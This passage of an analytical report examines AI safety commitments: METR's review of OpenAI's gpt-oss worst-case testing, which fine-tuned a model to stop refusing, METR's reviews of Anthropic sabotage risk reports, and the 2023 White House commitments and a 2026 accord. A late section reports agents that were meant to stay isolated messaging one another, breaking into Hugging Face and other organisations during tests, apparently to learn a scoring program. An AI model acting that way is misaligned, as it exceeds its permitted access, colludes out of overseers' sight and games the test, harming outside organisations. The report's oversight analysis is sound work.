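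The three organisations without a programme gave different reasons. One had put off starting one during a series of mergers. The head of a small American company thought its data too unimportant to need a programme and said that hiring someone made no financial sense. If a law required one, the company would pay an outside firm, "which would be just an exercise of money being spent". The third, a small Dutch technology company, lacked staff and worried that a policy it failed to follow would be worse than none.

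Companies can reasonably worry about publishing response times, because a researcher can prove when they miss them. The British law doesn't let companies stay silent until they are ready, so a small manufacturer without security staff has a reason to publish the vaguest promise the law allows. A participant at a larger company said that its lawyers hesitated to promise timelines, and that it disclosed as little as possible to limit its legal risk.

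Resistance also came from inside companies. Developers disliked hearing about flaws from strangers, and one participant recalled colleagues who insisted that their products had no vulnerabilities. Managers sometimes saw the programme only as a cost. These reactions reflect a lack of incentive more than a lack of ability, at least in large organisations that already employ people who could read the reports.

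Rivera Pérez and colleagues conclude that legal duties tend to reinforce a decision to adopt rather than prompt it. Eleven participants named access to outside expertise as a motive, and only four named legal reasons, which counts somewhat against the view that the law drove adoption. However, nearly all the programmes were at least two years old, and many were much older, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies that publish a policy because they have to. Ten of the 15 organisations were Dutch, most were large, and the researchers found few non-adopters willing to talk, although they wrote to 48 companies directly.

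### Advice and a pledge in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a disclosure policy for consumer devices but can't require one. Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025) followed 75 makers of smart home products and found that the number without an easy-to-find security contact fell from 21 to 10 in a year. Several companies said they had added a contact after the first survey came out. The number with a formal policy stayed at 51.

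Publicity and direct letters thus seem to have persuaded companies to take the easiest step, providing an address for reports, but not to promise publicly how they would treat those reports. The survey covers only one year and can't rule out other causes. Its adoption rate, 68%, is probably higher because it sampled well-known brands.

The two surveys also disagree about particular companies. Consumer Reports credits ADT, Chamberlain, Kidde and Moen with formal policies, while Copper Horse lists all four as having none. Copper Horse gives full marks to Aqara, Ecobee and TP-Link, which Consumer Reports lists as lacking a public policy. The surveys took place at slightly different times in 2025 and used different methods. Consumer Reports sent questionnaires as well as searching online, and a parent company's policy may or may not count for its brands. Even a measure that is meant to be publicly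 checkable is therefore open to dispute unless the people counting agree on what a policy is and where it must appear.

In May 2024, days after the British law took effect, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its voluntary Secure by Design pledge. Sixty-eight companies signed at the start, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Microsoft. The pledge has seven goals. To meet several of them, a company must show within a year that it has taken action to improve something "measurably", such as how many customers log in with more than a password. Each company chooses its own measure, so even a small gain can count as success.

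The goal on disclosure policies is more exact. Within a year, the company should publish a policy that lets the public test its products, provides a clear channel for reporting vulnerabilities, permits their eventual publication, and promises no legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith. Such a policy protects researchers better than the British law does, though the goal sets no response times.

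The pledge relies on companies to document their own progress publicly. CISA encourages those that fall short to tell it what they tried and what got in the way. This resembles "comply or explain", except that the explanation is optional and need not be public.

A count of signatories that now have policies would be weak evidence that the pledge worked. The pledge covers business software and leaves consumer devices outside its main scope, and companies that sell to businesses were already far ahead in adopting policies. In a separate sample of 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, Copper Horse found that 44 had a policy, and the figure did not change in 2025. These companies have an incentive that makers of cheap cameras lack, because large customers often ask suppliers about security before buying.

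### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act will extend the duty to nearly all software and connected hardware on the EU market. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will need a policy on coordinated disclosure, and those without one risk fines or having their products removed from the market. Unlike the British law, the Act also requires manufacturers to deal with the flaws they learn about.

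The effect of the policy duty will depend partly on the standard that explains it. Panesar and colleagues criticised a 2025 draft for accepting a customer service address as a way to report flaws, which they say has been disastrous for researchers in the past. The draft also asked manufacturers to appoint someone to coordinate reports only "where appropriate", so a company could decide not to appoint anyone. Panesar and colleagues thought the draft was written more for compliance testing than for use.

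Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product has had a separate duty to notify national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Moor gives the time limits as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. Some of the experts whom Panesar and colleagues consulted confused this duty with disclosure policies, which invite researchers to report flaws to the company. Panesar and colleagues attribute the confusion partly to an annex of the Act, which uses "disclose" for passing information about repaired flaws to an EU database. They expected the Act to raise adoption of policies in 2026, but the reporting duty does not itself require anyone to publish one.

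By early October 2026 the reporting duty was less than four weeks old, too recent for any annual survey to cover. Compliance will also be harder to verify than a policy on a web page, because the notifications go to the authorities and outsiders can't look up whether a particular manufacturer has sent them. Even a published total would leave out attacks that manufacturers never noticed or chose not to report.

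## Outside reviewers and OpenAI's gpt-oss tests: 17 recommendations and what became of them

Disclosure policies deal with finished products, but AI developers sometimes also ask selected outsiders for advice before releasing a model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it asked three reviewers to comment on how it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

One of the outside reviewers was METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It made 17 recommendations and later published a count of how many OpenAI had carried out. OpenAI also published an account, so readers can compare the two.

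### Why OpenAI asked for a review of its methods

OpenAI publicly released the weights of gpt-oss-120b (the numbers the model learned in training), so anyone can download the model and train it further. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could train it to stop refusing requests or to be better at causing harm. OpenAI could not then withdraw the model or add protections, so testing only the version it planned to release would have missed much of the risk.

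*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss by acting as an attacker. The company trained a private copy of the model to stop refusing requests, trained it further on biology or cybersecurity tasks, then measured its abilities. It assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

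OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded the model fell short of High in both fields.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the developer ran its tests instead of running their own, as they would in an independent evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company chose a methodology review for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat the training.

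That is a good reason not to ask outsiders to repeat the training, but they could still test the resulting model. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested a copy that OpenAI had already trained. SecureBio was also one of the three reviewers, along with METR and the researcher Daniel Kang.

The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model with similar training. They also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. They had a chance to improve the tests before release, but had to rely on OpenAI's description of what it had done.

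### The filter OpenAI set in advance

OpenAI told the reviewers beforehand what advice it would consider. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope if:

- it would draw out more of the model's dangerous capabilities in testing, or add evaluations;
- it was relevant to catastrophic risk;
- OpenAI could carry it out in 14 business days with data it could obtain.

OpenAI asked METR whether its criteria for a High rating were clear, but not whether they were valid or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

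A filter like this makes advice more usable, because reviewers who know the deadline can focus on changes that might still affect the tests, and the developer spends less time rejecting proposals it can't carry out. But 14 business days reflects OpenAI's schedule more than the limits of testing. A trial comparing novices with and without the model's help might be possible and worthwhile, yet take months.

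The filter also makes the adoption rate harder to interpret, since nobody knows what the reviewers would have proposed with a longer deadline. OpenAI could have asked them to list such advice separately, which would have taken little effort and shown readers what the deadline excluded.

### What OpenAI implemented

After running the final tests, OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. METR then read the published paper and made its own count. In the table below, "elicitation" means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that tests don't underestimate it.

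| Category | High-urgency items implemented | Other items implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None recommended | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| All | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI implemented 83% of the high-urgency items and 27% of the rest. It seems to have preferred advice on elicitation to advice on new evaluations, but much of that difference is due to urgency, since four of the seven elicitation items were high-urgency, compared with one of the six evaluation items. The only mitigation item was a low-priority suggestion that METR included because an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had allowed mitigations.

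Two of the five high-urgency recommendations that METR counted as implemented changed the experiment. Both concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. METR asked for extra checks on the test, and OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. METR also asked OpenAI to train the private copy on material closer to the test. OpenAI had another model, o3, insert errors into existing procedures, and trained the copy to find them.

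The other three mostly required more analysis or clearer reporting. OpenAI stated its assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, and it published results that helped separate refusals from lack of ability. METR had also asked for graphs showing how performance in biology and cybersecurity changed as the model used more computing power to answer. METR found such graphs for only one evaluation but still counted the recommendation as implemented. OpenAI reported in the model card that it had added them for both fields.

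OpenAI implemented fewer than half of METR's recommendations, even though the reviewers had been told to propose only what it could do in 14 business days. This suggests that feasibility wasn't the main obstacle. But METR may have underestimated the work, and a team that can finish any one of 17 tasks in that time may not be able to finish all of them. OpenAI probably used the urgency labels to decide what to do first.

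### Why the totals differ

METR's table shows 8 of the 17 recommendations as implemented, but METR also wrote that OpenAI had indicated in the model card that it incorporated 9. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria for a High rating, which METR counted as partly addressed and OpenAI listed as implemented.

The model card can't confirm this because it gives no separate figure for METR. OpenAI combined the advice of all three reviewers into 22 recommendations and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 labelled high-urgency. METR may have mistaken that 9 for a count of its own recommendations.

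The two accounts can't both be right if they use the same counting method. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made five between them. But METR made only six of the 12 high-urgency recommendations, which would leave six for the other two. OpenAI may have merged overlapping advice or assigned some urgency labels differently. OpenAI's appendix also lists ten implemented items, not 11.

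By both counts, though, OpenAI acted more often on the high-urgency advice. By its own figures, it acted on 75% of that advice and only two of the other ten recommendations.

### Three rejected recommendations

OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three high-urgency recommendations. None of these three recommendations matches METR's six high-urgency items, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang. OpenAI gave no reasons in the model card for the other eight recommendations it did not act on.

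One reviewer wanted every evaluation to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in some tests and expected little gain from rerunning the rest. Wallace and colleagues tried a related method on one biology test, taking the most common of several answers, and found no improvement. Their result gives some support to OpenAI's expectation but doesn't settle the matter, because picking the best answer can work where picking the most common one doesn't.

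Another recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA in deciding whether a model is High, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it provided a safety signal that no other test did and that broader changes to its criteria were outside the scope of this release.

The choice could have mattered a great deal because, according to METR, ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which o3 and gpt-oss-120b both scored below the expert threshold, so by the time of release OpenAI's case did not depend on ProtocolQA alone.

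In the third rejected recommendation, the reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate how much an open model could help attackers by answering requests that closed models refuse. A closed model, which people can use only through its developer's service, may be more capable but refuse dangerous requests. An attacker could give it the harmless parts of a task and use an open model for the rest.

OpenAI answered that most of its tests use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. It said closed models rarely refuse these substitutes, so the comparison would show little about real malicious tasks. This is a sound objection to using those tests, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's underlying question, which would need different tests.

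### The criteria for a High rating

METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for rating a model High, to justify them, and to explain why it included ProtocolQA in its tests. OpenAI answered the last request, saying that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure.

OpenAI described its criteria to METR as "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the matter again after the paper appeared, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it had set before seeing the results. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

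The two answers are compatible if the thresholds are one part of a broader judgement. One reason to use judgement is that a test can turn out to be faulty, as the earlier version of ProtocolQA did. But if a company keeps its thresholds private, outsiders can't tell whether it changed them after seeing a model's scores.

METR preferred published thresholds that stay the same from one model to the next, but acknowledged that this is difficult when a developer adds new tests. As a compromise, it suggested that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. A dated list of scores would be easier to check than "clear criteria", the phrase in METR's original recommendation. OpenAI could write in the model card that it had clarified its criteria and count the item as implemented, even if METR still found them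 unclear.

The adoption rule may explain why this item went differently from the other five, which required staff time and made OpenAI's evidence look stronger. Published thresholds would also make it easier for outsiders to challenge the rating of every future model. OpenAI has not given this as its reason, and it may think that fixed thresholds lead to worse decisions.

### How reliable METR's count is

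METR graded OpenAI's response to METR's own advice. It had some reason to be generous, because a high score suggests that its reviews are useful and it needs developers' cooperation to do more of them. Its lenient mark for the graphs is consistent with that incentive, but METR was stricter than OpenAI on the High criteria and said so publicly.

A nondisclosure agreement required METR to send its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reported that OpenAI's review led to one material edit but did not change METR's conclusions. When discussing OpenAI's response on the High criteria, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers the content of unpublished drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. Readers therefore can't see whether OpenAI changed its text on the one high-urgency item that METR considered unfinished.

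OpenAI later published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. One lets assessors use their work in non-commercial research publications, but only if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. The contract terms are also confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review can prevent mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how critics describe disputed facts. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

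METR's check also covered only what OpenAI published, not its internal work. Readers can see OpenAI's assumptions about attackers in the paper, but they can't confirm from it that the training used the new material.

The count also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without advice. METR treats the training on faulty laboratory procedures as a response to its recommendation, but Wallace and colleagues write that they built this material because their initial experiments had shown that finding such errors was the model's weakest area compared with experts. Both explanations may be true. The review did lead to visible changes, but probably fewer than the 8 of 17 counted.

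### Later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest later comparisons are METR's reviews of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. These reviews assess written arguments about risk rather than a single set of experiments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion but objected to parts of the argument.

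Both documents went through several drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so more of the original ones were dropped than the difference suggests. METR also described one recommendation that Anthropic accepted, which was to summarise some of the evidence Anthropic had removed from the public version.

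The same review exposed a mistake that a published document alone probably would not have. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

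In 2026, METR began publishing reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) recommended that readers use its review of the original. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, lists every issue METR dropped after Anthropic's changes: two significant, six minor and one that private correspondence had already partly settled.

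| Subject of METR's review | Result that METR published | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests (2025) | 8 of 17 recommendations implemented | Had to approve the text; METR removed one comparison |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report (2025) | Issues fell from 23 to 12 | Reviewed the text; made no changes |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 9 issues removed | Could veto publication; METR reworded one issue |

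These results measure different things. A developer can remove an issue by explaining its reasoning better or withdrawing a weak claim, without changing how it tests or protects a model. METR also made recommendations about practice, such as extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. The review doesn't list which of these Anthropic accepted or why it declined others. The gpt-oss exchange was more informative on that point, even though the totals conflict.

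Publishing both versions does let readers see a developer's corrections. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make and no longer objected to how the evidence was presented.

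This also shows that a reviewer with access to confidential material can publish serious criticism. But Anthropic's right to veto the earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6 makes it hard to know how typical the published reviews are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms of a newer pilot with several companies as a meaningful improvement on having to submit reports for approval. Even so, a company could remove non-public information about itself, and until it had approved the use of that information, it could withdraw without a public announcement. If companies that expect criticism are more likely to withdraw, the published reviews will be more favorable than developers' overall record warrants.

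Developers also have some choice over whether to have a review at all. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers external review of its risk reports, including the choice of reviewers and their access. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

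## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

METR reviewed one developer at a time, by invitation, whereas the US government has twice asked leading AI companies to sign a shared set of promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments, which 16 companies eventually signed. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration obtained a one-page accord on internal controls and audits, which six companies signed. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking either set of promises.

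Researchers have used public information to score how well companies kept the 2023 commitments. They also proposed rules for writing better commitments, which are useful for judging the accord while it is too new to have results.

### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the companies promised:

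1. Test new models for dangerous capabilities and harms to society, using both staff and outside experts who act as attackers ("red-teaming").
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example by watermarking them.
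6. Publish reports on each major model's abilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The third commitment was fairly exact in its wording: companies would limit access to model weights to employees whose jobs required it. In the seventh, they committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without saying how much would be enough. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the testing commitment named no common tests or benchmarks.

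The scope was also odd. Where a commitment referred to particular models, the July version covered only those more powerful than anything yet released, including GPT-4. On a strict reading, a company that never overtook the industry's leaders owed nothing under those commitments. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

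The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre, a director of the think tank Center for a New American Security, called them valuable in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but wrote that they had to lead to binding regulations. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

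### From a sentence to a score

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. For each company, they used only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately, and all four discussed the disagreements.

The promise to limit access to model weights shows how this worked:

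1. The White House text requires "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it".
2. The researchers made this one indicator. To pass, a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights themselves. Restricting access to code or data was not enough.
3. OpenAI had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. It scored 1.
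4. Anthropic had described tools for managing access but had not specifically stated that they restricted access to weights. It scored 0.

Microsoft scored 1 for controlling and logging access to its AI technology, although the published justification doesn't mention weights either. The difference between passing and failing could therefore be small. Google also passed, and Palantir received the point by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models, the most capable kind. The other 12 companies scored 0.

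A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights without saying so in the documents the researchers read. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. Because the study measures disclosure, it is only indirect evidence of what companies did.

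Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but scored zero for both kinds, because its descriptions didn't show what the exercises covered or how it had organised them. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each received a pass for external red-teaming by taking part in the same public testing event.

A score of 1 is also weaker evidence than it seems. It is usually based on the company's own statement, so the study counts what this report calls claimed adoption in other cases.

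### What the scores were

Companies met an average of 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
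| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% for marking content is misleading because half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images and received full marks by default. Without the default points on this commitment and on the security of model weights, the overall average would be about 46%.

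The paper's abstract gives 17% for the security of weights, with 11 companies at zero, while the results give 22.9%. Palantir accounts for the difference, because the higher figure includes its three default points and the lower one matches a count in which it scores zero. Removing those points also lowers the overall average from 53.3% to 52.7%, which may partly explain why the published abstract by Wang and colleagues gives 52%.

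### Security of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or the expense of training it. The study checked for three protections: a secure environment for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on staff access. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each showed evidence of two, and Amazon and Google each showed evidence of one. The other 11 companies showed no evidence of any. Anthropic was the only company to disclose an insider threat programme.

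Secrecy is a plausible explanation for these low scores, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Companies also have a strong reason to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable property, so many that scored zero probably had some protection.

Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security, but they note that each of the three protections had been disclosed by at least one company. They conclude that others could disclose more without harming themselves. This is convincing for basic facts, since Anthropic gave attackers little help by revealing that it had an insider threat programme. A detailed account of how the programme worked could help them more.

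Even if secrecy explains most of the zeros, the public can't tell whether developers protect their models adequately. A developer has reason to spend enough to protect its own business, but if criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, others would bear much of the damage.

The commitment also suited some companies poorly. Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI had published the weights of the models on which the researchers scored them. They still needed to protect weights before release, but had little reason to guard against theft once anyone could download them.

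### Incentives, wording and poor fit

Private benefit explains some of the differences within a single commitment. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only five published results from tests for severe dangers, and five published results from adversarial testing, although the same report could have included everything. Some smaller companies may not have had the staff to run such tests, so feasibility probably mattered too.

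Information sharing shows a similar contrast. Every company earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information, through agreements that let the institute test their models. Joining a consortium is much easier than opening a model to government testers, but such sharing can also be confidential, and companies may not be allowed to describe it.

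Companies scored low on rewarding people who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Most of those eight probably had no bounty programme for their AI systems, rather than a secret one, because a bounty attracts few reports if nobody knows about it. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, since companies benefit from publicising bounties. They cite earlier research which found that companies' policies discourage outside testers, some of whom fear legal action.

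The average of 34% nevertheless understates compliance. The White House text lets a company create a new bounty, contest or prize "or" add its AI systems to an existing bounty programme. The study scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one got half marks. If either action is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise and the average rises to 50%.

Vague wording made the scores less reliable. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions (about 24%), and the researchers named ambiguous wording as a main reason. However, vaguer commitments did not consistently score lower. The seventh commitment was the vaguest but averaged 55%, well above the more exact commitment on model weights.

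The researchers had to choose how generously to read each vague phrase. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms can prevent the detection of abuse. OpenAI received no credit for "empowering trust and safety teams" because it did not mention such a team, although it had a safety and security committee. No company received credit for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI received no credit for it because the fund's description covered the technology's capabilities but not its nature, limits and impact.

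Scores also varied by type of company. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that does so, which explains at most seven of the 33 percentage points between the groups. Most of the gap probably reflects the members' larger safety teams and their focus on advanced models, which the commitments were written for. Scale AI, by contrast, received no credit for testing other developers' models, which was part of its business.

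The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing practices matched the commitments better. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much any company changed because it signed. This lack of a baseline is a problem for most adoption rates.

### Three rules for writing commitments

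Wang and colleagues recommend that the authors of future commitments follow three rules:

- **Be precise.** State the goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it.
- **Target the right companies.** Write the commitment for a particular company or for a particular role, such as training models or running a platform.
- **Let the public verify it.** Require companies to publish what they did, for example in a report six months after signing.

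The third rule exposes companies that break their promises, and a report of what changed after signing would also help with the baseline problem. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, so the rule works best when the report includes evidence that someone else can check.

Some companies had voluntarily published progress reports, but they tended to interpret the commitments in their own favour. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments, including overlapping ones such as those made at the 2024 Seoul summit, beside the actions meant to fulfil it. Readers can use the page to challenge specific claims, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic has taken those actions.

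### The incidents before the accord

In 2026 AI developers found that their models had entered other organisations' computers. The models were working as agents, meaning they could use software tools and take a series of actions without a person approving each one.

In the largest known case, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

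Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had reported four such cases and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Outsiders suffered the harm, but they could also detect it. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

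On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower and more closely supervised development. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could in principle watch tests as they happen, whereas METR had to rely on OpenAI's written description when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests.

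It is unclear whether embedded evaluators have since started work at either company. Hiring an auditor under the accord would not necessarily fulfil the pledge, because an auditor can visit occasionally without working inside the company.

Meanwhile, in June President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that officials discussed the framework with AI companies on 4 August and had no plans to make the details public. Unless the framework is published, outsiders can't judge whether companies follow it.

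### The accord's four layers

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon's founder and the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

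Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits" for each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

| Layer | What the wording settles | What each company can decide | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | They must cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to technical systems | Which tests to run, how often, and which results require action | Break-ins that a victim or developer discloses |
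| Internal team | It must check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size, budget and power to stop work | Whatever the company publishes |
| External auditor or evaluator | Someone independent must assess the controls | Whom to choose and what standard to use | Whatever the company publishes |
| Board committee | Independent directors must receive reports and oversee repairs | Who counts as independent and how often they meet | Whatever the company publishes |

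The accord's most precise goal is in its first layer, which says that companies should ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A break-in at another company would clearly count as a failure, and the victim might detect it. But the accord sets no test that a company must pass before it deploys an agent. Developers have also not shown that they can ensure this, since three of the six signatories had just reported such incidents. A commitment to detect and stop unauthorised connections within a stated time would be easier to keep and to check.

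The rest of the first layer is less specific. Companies should use "robust" controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend). Two companies could both follow this advice while doing very different amounts of testing.

In the accord's second layer, companies promise to "empower" an internal team. The 2023 commitments used the same word, and Wang and colleagues had to interpret it. They decided that an empowered team needed enough resources and authority to deal with risks, and they found public evidence of one at only Google and Inflection. The accord doesn't define the word either, so a company could satisfy the wording by giving an existing team a new title. It would be more meaningful to require authority to halt a test or delay a release, and a company could publish who holds that authority.

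The accord's third layer, independent auditing, goes further than the 2023 commitments, under which outside experts helped to test models but nobody audited the companies' controls. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* calls the auditing the agreement's most interesting feature, but notes that the accord names no auditors and sets no technical standards for them. The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a company could pass with a weak control that works as designed.

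Companies also choose their auditors, so they may look for lenient ones, as Anderson argued of software vendors under the Common Criteria. An AI company might decide against this because an incident soon after a favourable audit would embarrass both the company and the auditor. But that deterrent is weak if the public never learns who the auditor was or what it found.

The fourth layer should be the easiest to verify, because a company can publish the names of the directors on the committee without revealing anything about its security. Checking whether the committee does its job would require meeting minutes or a summary of its decisions, and the accord calls for neither.

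The 2026 accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which were much the same for 16 companies with very different businesses. The accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it does not define "frontier", and it gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same duties as OpenAI. Several large AI companies have not signed it.

The accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments on public verification. The commitments required reports on new models. Under the accord, auditors report to the board, and companies don't have to publish the findings. The accord also leaves out the security of model weights and rewards for outside researchers, two areas where companies had scored poorly. An auditor could check confidentially that a company protects its weights and publish only the conclusion, but none of the accord's four layers includes this.

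Here is an invented version of the third layer that comes closer to the three rules:

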